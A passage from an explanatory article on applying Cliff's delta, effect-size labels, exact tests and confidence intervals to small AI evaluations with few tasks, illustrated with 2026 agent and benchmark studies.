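On task 3, for example, A wins 19 of the 25 pairs of runs, loses 3 and ties 3, so δ is 16/25 = 0.64.

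Averaging the runs first gives back the original data, with a standard δ of 0.48 and a within-task delta of +1.00. The last column averages 4.20/5 = 0.84. Pooling all the runs gives 419 wins, 148 losses and 58 ties, so δ is 271/625 = 0.43.

The 0.84 is lower than the within-task delta of +1.00 because it accounts for the chance of a bad run by A or a good one by B. If both systems attempted the same randomly chosen task once, A would do better 84 percentage points more often than B. The +1.00 compares only the systems' average scores on each task. With a single run per task, the two calculations give the same result.

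The choice also depends on the scale. Averaging several runs assumes equal steps between scores, which may not hold for a rubric, while computing δ within each task needs only the order of the scores. Kitchenham and Madeyski recommend computing effect sizes separately within *blocks*, which are groups of results obtained under the same conditions. In their example, programmers try two code-reading techniques on two different programs, and the analyst computes an effect size for each program and averages the two. Their formula for the uncertainty combines the variances within each block, so for AI runs it would measure how much the result might change with new runs on the same tasks, but not with different tasks.

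### How studies from 2026 treated repeated measurements

CAX-Agent is a program in which a language model writes scripts for MAPDL, software that simulates how structures respond to forces, vibration and heat. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of handling a failed script: giving up, applying four fixed repair rules, or having the model read the error log and rewrite the script. They ran each strategy three times on the same 50 tasks, for 150 runs per strategy and 450 in total. Each run could earn up to 10 points. A human rater gave up to 4 for the result, and the rest depended on how independently and efficiently the program worked.

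Rewriting by the model beat the repair rules (δ = 0.81) and giving up (δ = 0.87), and the repair rules beat giving up (δ = 0.57), all with p < 0.001. Lin and colleagues calculated these figures as if the 150 runs were independent, although they acknowledge that runs of the same task are correlated. When they repeated the comparisons with each task's average score, the ranking of the strategies and the direction of each effect stayed the same.

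That check does not address the main problem, which is that pooling equal numbers of runs can make p-values much too small and confidence intervals much too narrow, even though it seldom changes the direction of δ. Lin and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 to eliminate random variation, so the second and third runs may have added little information. They report completion rates of 92.7% for rewriting and 77.3% for the repair rules, with 95% intervals that do not overlap (88.5% to 96.8%, and 70.6% to 84.0%). If the three runs at a task always agreed, the intervals should be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as wide, and they would overlap. Rewriting is probably the better strategy, given the 50 shared tasks and the large gaps in the total score, but pooling runs would be far riskier with five tasks.

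Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, distinguished the number of scenarios from the number of scores. They tested 49 models on conversations with a simulated user who wanted emotional support, with 30 scenarios for each topic, such as grief or loneliness. A language model graded each conversation twice. They used Cliff's delta to compare neighbouring tiers of the same model family, and calculated its confidence intervals with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result. Huang and colleagues resampled scenarios rather than single grades.

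The two grades for a conversation therefore never count as independent evidence, which matters because they were nearly the same. The variation between repeated grades by the same judge was 0.095, compared with 1.439 between different judges, so a grade from another model would have added much more than a second grade from the same one.

Other studies also keep the runs of a task together. On a benchmark of conversations with simulated customers, *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) averages the four trials of each task before resampling. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran each configuration five times on 15 tasks and grouped the attempts by task in their statistical comparisons. Their best configuration passed 98.7% of its attempts (74 of 75), solving 14 tasks every time and the other four times out of five.

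Tasks may not be independent either. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* also uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from only twelve code repositories, one of which supplies 46% of them. Five tasks from the same repository might behave more like one or two independent tasks. Resampling also cannot make up for having few tasks. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) resamples groups of results that share a task. One of its analyses has only eight such groups, so the paper uses that result for interpretation rather than as confirmation.

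### Pass or fail

If every result is simply a pass (1) or a fail (0), δ is the difference between the two pass rates. A has the higher score only when A passes and B fails, and the lower score only when the reverse happens. With pass rates $p_A$ and $p_B$,

$$\delta = p_A(1-p_B) - (1-p_A)p_B = p_A - p_B$$

because the two $p_A p_B$ terms cancel.

Suppose the pass mark is 5 out of 10. A then passes four of the five tasks and B passes two. Each of A's four passes beats each of B's three fails, which gives 12 wins. A's one fail loses to each of B's two passes, which gives 2 losses, and the other 11 pairs are ties. So δ is (12 − 2)/25 = 0.40, which equals the difference in pass rates, 80% minus 40%.

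Medical researchers call this quantity the *absolute risk reduction*. *Improved RIDIT statistic approach provides more intuitive and informative interpretation of EQ-5D*, an article about a health questionnaire, credits Shepstone with showing the equivalence. The *orddom* manual also gives the inverse of this quantity, the *number needed to treat*. Here it is 1/0.40 = 2.5, so A solves one more task than B for every 2.5 tasks each attempts.

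The dispute over matching disappears with pass or fail scores, because delta is the same whether or not tasks are matched. Tasks that both systems pass add equally to both pass rates, so the difference in pass rates comes only from tasks that one system passes and the other fails. A alone passes tasks 2 and 3, and B alone passes none, so the within-task delta is also 2/5 − 0/5 = 0.40. If every task has the same number of runs, pooling the runs or averaging the per-task deltas also gives the difference in pass rates.

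However, averaging the runs first can give a very different answer. If A solves each task in three of five runs and B solves each in two of five, their pass rates differ by 20 percentage points. But averaging gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 on every task, so A has the higher score in every pair and δ is +1.00. For repeated pass or fail runs, it is better to report the difference in pass rates and use the task averages only to estimate the uncertainty.

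Turning graded scores into passes and fails also discards information, and the result depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, both systems pass four tasks and δ is 0. With a pass mark of 4, δ is 0.20, and with 5 it is 0.40. In the CAX-Agent comparison, rewriting beat the repair rules with δ = 0.81 on the total score, but the completion rates of 92.7% and 77.3% give δ = 0.15. Part of the gap between these two δ values arises because the repair rules required a confirmation step, which always lost them points for independence.

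Verbal labels made for graded scores therefore fit pass or fail scores poorly. Lin and colleagues use common cut-offs that call δ small from 0.147, medium from 0.33 and large from 0.474. Those values came from the overlap between bell-shaped curves, which poorly model scores that can only be 0 or 1. With five pass or fail tasks, a lead of one task is always "small", two is always "medium" and three or more is always "large", so the label only restates the lead less precisely. Labels can also hide differences in how often systems fail. A system that passes 99% of its tasks has a "negligible" δ of 0.02 over one that passes 97%, but it fails only a third as often.

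## Where do the labels "small", "medium" and "large" come from?

The usual cut-offs for Cliff's delta, which Lin and colleagues used for CAX-Agent, apply to its absolute value. A δ is "negligible" below 0.147, "small" from 0.147, "medium" from 0.33 and "large" from 0.474. The δ of 0.48 between A and B is therefore barely "large", and it would be "medium" if B had scored a tenth of a point more on task 4.

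Researchers usually credit these cut-offs to *Appropriate Statistics for Ordinal Level Data*, a 2006 conference paper by Romano, Kromrey and colleagues. Romano and colleagues asked whether t-tests and Cohen's d were suitable for comparing groups on ratings like those in the National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE), in which university students rate, for example, how often they take part in class discussions.

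The cut-offs have spread well beyond student surveys. Metsämuuronen suggests that R packages like *effsize*, whose labels follow these cut-offs, may explain why non-parametric effect sizes are becoming more popular. *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017) extracted 513 effect sizes from papers in that field, of which 63 were Cliff's delta. In AI research, *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) treats the cut-offs as conventional in a protocol for measuring which brands language models recommend.

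### How 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 became 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474

The psychologist Jacob Cohen originally proposed the labels for Cohen's d in the 1960s, with 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) repeats his illustrations of each size. A small difference is about the difference in mean height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, a medium one is visible to the naked eye, and a large one is like that between 13- and 18-year-old girls.

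To get from d to δ, the 2006 cut-offs use the overlap between two normal curves with the same spread. For a d of 0.8, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The means are 0.8 standard deviations apart, so the curves cross 0.4 standard deviations from each mean.
2. The share of each curve beyond the crossing point is 1 − Φ(0.4) = 0.345. These two tails make up the overlap, which has an area of 0.689.
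3. Each curve has an area of 1, so together they cover 2 − 0.689 = 1.311.
4. The part that lies under only one curve is 1.311 − 0.689 = 0.622.
5. As a share of the whole covered area, this is 0.622/1.311 = 0.474.

Cohen called this share $U_1$. In general,

$$U_1 = \frac{2\Phi(d/2) - 1}{\Phi(d/2)}$$

Cohen's table gives non-overlaps of 14.7%, 33.0% and 47.4% for d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last step treats a δ of 0.147 as equivalent to a non-overlap of 14.7%, and likewise for the other two. The three decimals suggest more precision than the method has. The first cut-off is slightly off, because the exact non-overlap for a d of 0.2 is 14.76%. Rounding Φ(0.1) to four decimals before dividing gives Cohen's 14.7%.

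### Why the conversion is wrong

The last step fails because δ does not measure non-overlap. It can be 0 even when two systems have no score in common.

Normal curves rule out such extreme cases, but δ differs from non-overlap even there. McGraw and Wong's formula for normal scores divides the difference in means by the square root of the summed variances. If both systems have the same standard deviation, the result is d/√2, so A's score is higher with a probability of Φ(d/√2). δ is twice this probability minus 1:

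$$\delta = 2\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

| Cohen's d | Non-overlap ($U_1$) | δ for normal scores | A12 for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The last column contains the cut-offs usually credited to Vargha and Delaney. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil, 2019) explains how they follow directly from Cohen's. Compared with these cut-offs, the 2006 ones are 31% too high for small effects, 19% for medium and 11% for large.

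Non-overlap also has more than one definition. Dividing by the area under one curve, instead of the total area the two curves cover together, would give thresholds of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.31. A δ of 0.32 would then be large instead of small.

Meissel and Yao defend the 2006 approach. They call non-overlap a "bridge" between δ and d, and argue that it gives an unbiased estimate of d when scores are not normal, because δ assumes nothing about their distribution. In their comparison of teachers' ratings at two schools, the δ of 0.12 converts to a d of 0.16. Calculating d directly from the ratings, with Hedges' correction, gives 0.31, so they conclude that the usual method overestimates the effect by 0.15.

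However, the direct formula converts a δ of 0.12 to a d of 0.21, so about a third of the apparent bias comes from the bridge. The many ties may explain some of the rest, because a formula for continuous scores doesn't account for them.

The direct formula is limited too, because it holds only for normal scores with equal spread. Kitchenham and Madeyski therefore also work out the expected δ for three other distributions. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal curve, d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to δ values of 0.14, 0.33 and 0.49. These happen to be close to the 2006 cut-offs, although those came from normal curves. If every score within a fixed range is equally likely, the same d values correspond to δ values of 0.11, 0.27 and 0.41.

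So no single set of cut-offs for δ matches Cohen's labels for every kind of score. This is awkward, since many researchers choose δ because their scores are not normally distributed. Żatuchin, for example, recommends it for counts of recommended brands, which are whole numbers and often zero. δ is fine for such data, but labelling it "small", "medium" or "large" means assuming a normal distribution again.

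### The same result with different labels

Some studies use neither set. Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022), in *Agile Effort Estimation*, call an A12 of at least 0.6 small, at least 0.7 medium and at least 0.8 large, and note that these thresholds are "not definitive". The equivalent thresholds for δ are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Cut-offs | Small from δ = | Medium from | Large from | δ = 0.30 | δ = 0.45 | A and B (δ = 0.48) |
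|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | 0.147 | 0.33 | 0.474 | small | medium | large |
| Vargha and Delaney | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.43 | medium | large | large |
| Tawosi and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | small | medium | medium |

The choice can noticeably change how a study reads. Tawosi and colleagues tested Deep-SE, a neural network that estimates how much work a software task will take. They compared its errors with those from simply predicting the average of past tasks, and Deep-SE did significantly better on 11 of 16 projects. The A12 values for those 11 projects ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. Here is how many would get each label:

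| Cut-offs | Negligible | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tawosi and colleagues | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Romano and colleagues | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Vargha and Delaney | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Two of the 11 improvements are medium or large under the study's cut-offs, compared with five under Vargha and Delaney's.

*Do Performance Aspirations Matter for Guiding Software Configuration Tuning?* (2023) also uses 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. It calls this a "stricter interpretation" and justifies it on the grounds that it had 100 runs instead of the usual 30. But more runs narrow the confidence interval for A12 without changing its true value, so they don't justify different labels.

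Even studies that use the same three numbers can label the same effect differently. In *We're Not Gonna Break It! Consistency-Preserving Operators for Efficient Product Line Configuration*, Horcas, Strüber and colleagues (2022) treat 0.56 as roughly where small effects begin. Hamis and colleagues treat it as where small effects end, so an A12 of 0.60 is small in one paper and medium in the other. To find how many runs of a random simulation are enough for stable results, Hamis and colleagues compare batches of runs from the same simulation and look for a difference that is at most small, so an upper limit suits their purpose. But their scale stops at 0.71, so it has no label for A and B's 0.74. They also describe the labels as levels of "statistical significance", a term that normally refers to p-values.

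The choice of cut-offs matters less when effects are very large. Horcas and colleagues compared their tool for configuring software with two others, and every A12 for solution quality was at least 0.86, except in the smallest test case. Values that high would count as large under all of these conventions except the scale that stops at 0.71.

With five scores per system and no ties, the 2006 cut-offs and Vargha and Delaney's give different labels to three of the possible positive values of δ (0.12, 0.28 and 0.44). With five tasks and no ties, the within-task delta's only possible positive values are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so the 2006 cut-offs would label it small or large but never medium. There is little reason to apply those cut-offs to matched tasks anyway, because they came from comparisons of two separate groups. Under either set of cut-offs, a label does not show whether chance could explain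 the result. With five scores each, two equally good systems would produce a "large" δ by the 2006 cut-offs more than a fifth of the time.

### Cohen's own caution

Cohen never meant his values for d as a general standard, so correcting the conversion would not make the labels meaningful. According to *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, he described the cut-offs as arbitrary and as a last resort for fields without better guidance. He also wrote that the labels are relative, and that a study's discipline, research method and goals should take precedence whenever possible.

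Other researchers have proposed different cut-offs for d. For social psychology, *Benchmarks* lists 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for small, medium and large effects, which Lovakov and Agadullina based on published results. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) starts small effects at 0.2, as Cohen did, but moderate ones at 0.6 and large ones at 1.2. It adds "very large" from 2.0 and "extremely large" from 4.0. A and B's d of 0.80 is large by Cohen's cut-offs and by those for social psychology, but moderate on this scale.

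NSSE, which runs the student survey, has stopped using Cohen's values for its main measures. *Contextualizing Student Engagement Effect Sizes*, a study of how much 984 US institutions differed from comparable ones in 2013 and 2014, argues for cut-offs based on the differences that actually occur (described in NSSE, 2019). In its *stats guide*, NSSE now calls a d above 0.1 small, above 0.3 medium and above 0.5 large. For normally distributed scores, these correspond to δ values of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.28. A δ of 0.30 would therefore be large by NSSE's current cut-offs but small by those in the 2006 paper about the same survey.

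AI researchers could derive their own cut-offs in the same way, by collecting δ values from many published comparisons. This would show whether a δ of 0.48 is unusual, but not whether it matters. If most published comparisons were between nearly identical systems, even a trivial improvement would count as large. δ also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. In the earlier example, the extra points for easier tasks lowered δ from 0.48 to 0.20, which would change the label from large to small even though A's advantage on each task stayed the same.

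### What could replace the labels

Education researchers have found more informative comparisons than Cohen's cut-offs. In 2008, Hill, Bloom, Black and Lipsey proposed comparing a teaching programme's effect with how much pupils normally learn in a year. *Benchmarks* gives their figures for reading, where the average yearly gain is a d of 0.97 between first and second grade but only 0.06 between eleventh and twelfth. A programme with a d of 0.10 therefore adds about a tenth of a year's progress for the youngest pupils and more than a year's for the oldest. By Cohen's cut-offs, the effect would be less than small in both cases.

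For AI systems, the natural equivalent is the difference between successive generations of a model on the same tasks. Suppose the previous version of system A scored 1, 4, 4, 7 and 7, for a mean of 4.6. The new version's mean is 6.0, a gain of 1.4 points. A's lead over B is 2 points, about 1.4 times that gain. Cliff's δ is 0.36 between the two versions of A and 0.48 between A and B. Both values come from the same tasks and rubric, so the mix of easy and hard tasks affects them similarly. Readers also learn more from "somewhat more than the last upgrade" than from "large". However, the gain between generations is itself only an estimate from five tasks, and generations can differ a lot in how much they improve.

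Hill and colleagues also compared effects with gaps that policymakers care about, such as the gap between richer and poorer pupils. An AI evaluation can do the same with the gap between a simple baseline and an expert. ResearchGym has both for every task. On its reward task, a score of 0.94 would close about two thirds of the gap between the baseline (0.83) and the researchers' own method (1.0). Someone who has never heard of an effect size can easily understand this.

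All of these comparisons work best in the original units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends that computing researchers start with the absolute effect, such as "mean latency reduced by 70 ms", and add the percentage change if it helps. If a rubric is only ordinal, a difference in points is harder to interpret, so it is better to describe what the higher grade means in practice, such as a proof that needs minor instead of major revisions.

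Someone choosing between systems can decide in advance on the *smallest effect size of interest*, the smallest difference that would change the decision. Medical researchers do something similar when they ask how large an improvement must be for patients to notice it. *Benchmarks* lists several ways to set this value, including expert consensus and weighing costs against benefits. For example, suppose each rubric point saves an engineer ten minutes of corrections per task, and A is worth its higher price only if it saves at least 25 minutes per task. A then needs a lead of 2.5 points. Its actual lead of 2 points is too small to justify the price, even though its δ of 0.48 counts as large under the 2006 cut-offs.

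## What does an effect size offer that a significance test or an error bar does not?

A two-point lead and a δ of 0.48 describe A and B's ten scores, but two equally good systems would sometimes produce such scores by chance. Researchers usually account for this with a significance test or an error bar, but both work badly with five tasks. A test that makes few assumptions can rarely give a significant result, and the most common kind of error bar is too short.

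### Counting every rearrangement

If A and B were equally good, the labels "A" and "B" would be interchangeable, and every way of dealing them out among the ten scores would be equally likely. In an *exact test*, the researcher lists all of these ways and counts how many give a result at least as extreme as the real one:

1. Put all ten scores in one pool.
2. Split the pool into two groups of five in every possible way. There are 252 ways.
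3. Calculate δ for each split.
4. Count the splits whose δ is at least as far from 0 as the observed δ, in either direction, and divide by 252.

For A and B, 64 of the 252 splits have a δ of at least 0.48 or at most −0.48, so p ≈ 0.25. This calculation is the exact rank-sum test.

The most extreme result is *complete separation*, in which every score of one system exceeds every score of the other. Only two splits achieve this, one in each direction, so p can never be lower than 2/252 = 0.008. If there are no ties, each possible δ has its own p-value:

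| δ (either sign) | Splits at least as extreme | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 0.92 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 0.84 | 8 | 0.032 |
| 0.76 | 14 | 0.056 |
| 0.68 | 24 | 0.095 |
| 0.60 | 38 | 0.151 |
| 0.52 | 56 | 0.222 |

By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. With five scores per system, that requires a δ of at least 0.84, which means winning 23 of the 25 pairs.

Software often replaces the full count with an approximation based on the normal curve, which can produce p-values that the exact test could never give. With three scores per system there are only 20 splits, so the smallest possible p is 2/20 = 0.10. The simplest approximation gives 0.0495 for the same result, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses the exact count to avoid this and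 also reports Cliff's δ.

### Matched tasks are even more limited

A and B attempted the same five tasks, so a better test compares their scores task by task. If the systems were equally good, A's lead on each task would be as likely to be negative as positive. A's leads are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 points. Each can keep or change its sign, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. Only two of these, all positive and all negative, have a mean as far from 0 as the observed one, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625.

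This p-value, 0.0625, is the smallest that five matched tasks allow, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. It would be the same if A won every task by nine points.

| Scores per system | Smallest p, unmatched | Smallest p, matched |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

With six tasks, if system A beats system B on every one, a two-sided test gives p = 0.031. A one-sided test, which counts only leads for A, would give 1/32 = 0.031 with five tasks. But the one-sided test is legitimate only if the researchers decided beforehand to treat B winning every task as no finding.

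*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software environments, uses the same method on a larger scale. It groups related tasks into 14 families and changes the signs of a whole family together, which gives 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 sign patterns. In a comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 patterns were at least as extreme as the real result, so p = 0.0015. Changing each task's sign separately would probably have given a smaller p, but it would have treated related tasks as independent evidence.

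The unmatched test can reach 0.05 with five tasks, but ignoring the matching isn't a good way around the limit. Large differences in difficulty between tasks lower δ, so it seldom reaches 0.84 even if A is much better. This is why the unmatched test gives 0.25 for a system that won every task.

A matched t-test gives a very different result. A's mean lead is 2 points with a standard error of 0.32, so the lead is 6.3 standard errors and p is about 0.003. The p-value is this small because the five leads are similar in size and the test assumes that leads follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, five such similar leads are strong evidence that the true average lead is well away from zero.

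But we can't tell from five leads whether the assumption is true. Suppose A usually leads by about two points but crashes on a third of all tasks, scoring 0 where B averages 4. A's average lead over all tasks is then zero. The chance that five tasks include no crash is (2/3)<sup>5</sup> = 0.13, so about one evaluation in eight would look much like this one. The t-test would then give a p-value near 0.003 even though neither system has a higher average. The p-value of 0.0625 is less impressive, but it does not depend on the shape of the unseen scores.

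### What follows from a non-significant result

With only five scores per system, a non-significant result provides very little evidence about whether system A is better than system B. If scores were normal and A were truly 0.8 standard deviations better, an unmatched t-test would find a significant difference only about 20% of the time. This probability is the test's *power*, and it is even lower for the exact rank test. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether or not A is better.

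Low power also makes significant results likely to overestimate the effect. Suppose the true δ between two systems is 0.48, and many research groups compare them using five scores per system. The better system's lead will be significant only for groups that observe a δ of at least 0.84. If only those groups publish, every published estimate of the lead will be at least 75% too high.

The exaggeration can be even larger with matched tasks. Suppose A beats B on 70% of all tasks and loses on the rest, so the true within-task delta is 0.40. With six tasks, A's lead is significant only if A wins all six, which happens 12% of the time. When it does, the observed within-task delta is 1.00, two and a half times the true value.

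Publishing only significant results would also throw away useful evidence. If two groups each test A and B on a different set of five tasks and A wins every task, neither group can get a p-value below 0.0625. Together they have ten wins out of ten, which gives p = 2/1,024 = 0.002, but nobody can combine the results if both groups leave them unpublished because they weren't significant.

### Fifteen comparisons with the same p-value

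Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) faced these limits in *Humans vs. Machines*, which tested nine AI models on reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. The models analyzed two programs, RPC and Secrets, and could earn up to seven points for understanding each one. In the baseline condition, they explored a program step by step with an analysis tool. In the other conditions, they received the whole program at once, either as readable code reconstructed by one of four decompilers or as a low-level listing of instructions.

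Each model made five runs per program in each condition. Comparing every form with the baseline gave 9 × 5 × 2 = 90 comparisons of five scores against five. Doria and colleagues used an exact test over all 252 splits, but with the difference in means instead of δ. (For A and B, that version gives 72/252 = 0.29 instead of 0.25.)

With 90 comparisons, a few would probably be significant by chance. Doria and colleagues therefore used the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each one by the number of comparisons divided by its position in the list. Tied p-values all use the last of their positions.

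After correction, 15 of the 90 comparisons were significant. All 15 had complete separation, and all had the same adjusted p-value, 0.0476. One can work out this number without seeing any scores. Complete separation always gives 2/252, and 15 comparisons shared that value, so

$$\frac{2}{252} \times \frac{90}{15} = 0.0476$$

If one of the 15 comparisons had fallen short of complete separation, the other 14 would have had an adjusted p-value of 2/252 × 90/14 = 0.051, and none of the 90 would have been significant. A single run in one comparison could therefore have changed the conclusion about 14 others. The "15 significant results" are much less firm than they sound, even though the correction worked as intended.

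In another experiment, the models kept the analysis tool but received the original source code through it. None of the 18 comparisons was significant after correction. For any to be significant, at least three would have needed complete separation, because 2/252 × 18/3 is again 0.0476. If only one model had shown complete separation, its adjusted p-value would have been 0.14.

Doria and colleagues got around this by also testing the average effect over all nine models. They rearranged the labels only within each model's runs, which allows 252<sup>9</sup> combinations instead of 252. On average, source code improved scores by 0.80 points on RPC (adjusted p = 0.012) and 0.58 on Secrets (adjusted p = 0.0497). Evaluators with several systems can use this approach when each individual comparison is too small, although it doesn't show which systems improved. The p-values concern variation between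 runs on these two programs, so they are not evidence about other software, and adding more models would not change that.

The 15 results with equal p-values differ widely in size. Gemma 4 31B improved from 3.2 to 7.0 points on RPC with one decompiler's output, but a model that went from 5 points in every run to 6 in every run would have had the same p-value. In at least three of the 15 results, the score fell. Kimi K3 got worse on Secrets with two of the forms, and GPT-5.5 Pro got worse with one. The sign of δ shows the direction of a change, which a two-sided p-value does not. But δ is +1 for both the 3.8-point gain and the 1-point gain, so readers also need the difference in points to see which is larger.

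Doria and colleagues wanted to show that models were about as good as people, so they decided that a gap of up to one point was acceptable and tested whether they could rule out a larger one. The three frontier models in the study averaged 5.07 points on Secrets, compared with 5.50 for the ten best people. The lower confidence bound for the difference was −0.92, so the models passed. On RPC they averaged 5.20 against 6.70, with a lower bound of −2.21, and failed. Claims of "no important difference" need this kind of evidence, not just a non-significant result. The acceptable gap is also called the smallest effect size of interest.

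### Error bars made for large evaluations

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool, and estimates a system's average score over the whole pool. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed average. When two systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends computing the interval from the differences between their scores on each question.

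The justification is the *central limit theorem*. It says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, even if the scores themselves do not. How many is "many" depends on the scores, but Miller's own calculation suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. It uses the formula

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{D^2}$$

where $D$ is the difference to detect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a question. The 0.84 provides 80% power. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and a difference of three percentage points, $n$ is about 969. Turning the formula around for five questions gives $D = 0.42$, so two systems would have to differ by 42 percentage points. Even this is optimistic, since the formula uses the normal approximation and this example ignores variation between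 runs.

For A and B, Miller's matched interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 0.32, or 1.4 to 2.6 points. With only five scores, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. The multiplier that allows for this, 2.78, widens the interval to 1.1 to 2.9 points. If leads are normally distributed, intervals with the smaller multiplier contain the true average only 88% of the time, while those with the larger one contain it 95% of the time. The 95% figure depends on the same assumption of normality that made the t-test result look convincing.

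Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with pass-or-fail questions, where the true pass rate was known. They drew 100 pass rates at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which gave 80,000 in total. They then measured the *coverage* of each kind of interval, which is how often it contained the true pass rate.

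Even with 100 questions, 95% standard-error intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time, and their coverage was lower in smaller evaluations. Bootstrap intervals also had less than 95% coverage.

An exact calculation for the same set-up with five questions gives a coverage of only 64%. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a third of evaluations end with 0 or 5 passes. All the scores are then identical, so their standard deviation is zero and the error bar has no width. Taken literally, an error bar of zero width around five passes out of five would mean that the system is certain to pass every other task too. Changing the multiplier to 2.78 doesn't help, because the standard deviation it multiplies is zero.

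Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width error bars in practice, on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Graded scores can produce them too. In the reverse-engineering study, GPT-5.5 Pro scored exactly 6 on Secrets in all five baseline runs.

Better intervals exist for passes and fails. The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, leaves out pass rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. A system with a true pass rate of θ has a θ<sup>5</sup> chance of passing five tasks in a row. That chance is 2.5% when θ is about 0.48 and smaller when θ is lower, so the 95% interval after five passes runs from 0.48 to 1. The *Wilson interval* corrects the normal approximation, and a Bayesian interval is found by assuming that every pass rate is equally likely and then updating on the results.

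| Method (95%) | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0 to 0 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 1 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 1 |
| Bayesian | 0.00 to 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 1.00 |

With a pass mark of 5 out of 10, A passes four of the five tasks. The standard-error interval then includes a pass rate of 115%, which is impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. But the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true pass rate, which may be worth some extra width if mistakes would be serious. With any of the Wilson, Bayesian or exact intervals, five passes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of two in five.

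Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller's method explicitly assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for evaluations with thousands. They don't give an exact cutoff, since it would depend on the data, but they argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse in large evaluations. With five tasks, there is no good argument for using the standard-error interval on a pass rate.

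Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also used simulations to find methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and warns against bootstrap intervals. The resulting software, *evalstats*, reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo says the simulations only loosely informed this limit, but it is still a useful warning for anyone with five tasks, because it comes from a specialist in small evaluations.

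### What δ adds

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, while Cliff's δ describes only the size and direction of the difference. A δ of 0.48 gives p = 0.25 with five scores per system, but about 0.00004 with fifty. Someone who sees only the p-values might think the difference was much bigger with fifty scores. With hundreds of scores, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

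Cliff's delta (δ) also needs no assumption about the distribution of scores, and it works even when the standard error fails. If model A passes all five tasks and model B passes two, A's standard error is zero, so its error bar has no width, but δ is 0.60, the difference in pass rates.

In a small evaluation, the main advantage of an effect size is that it helps people read the result correctly. "No significant difference (p = 0.25)" can be misread as saying that A and B performed equally well. From "δ = 0.48, p = 0.25", readers can see that A scored higher much more often than B, but that five tasks aren't enough to rule out chance. Other researchers can also combine the effect size with later results, which they can't do with "not significant" alone.

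### What δ leaves out

δ does not measure uncertainty. With two scores per system, there are six ways to split the four scores between the systems, and in two of them one system has both of the higher scores. Two equally good systems would therefore produce a δ of +1 or −1 a third of the time. With five scores each, this would happen 0.8% of the time. Because δ is the same in both cases, reporting it without the number of scores can be as misleading as reporting a p-value without an effect size.

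This objection is right, but it is a reason to supplement δ rather than omit it. An exact p-value is the simplest addition, but it adds little because, without ties, it depends only on δ and the number of scores, and readers could look it up in the table above. An interval for δ is more informative because it shows which other values the data allow, although calculating one from five scores has its own problems.

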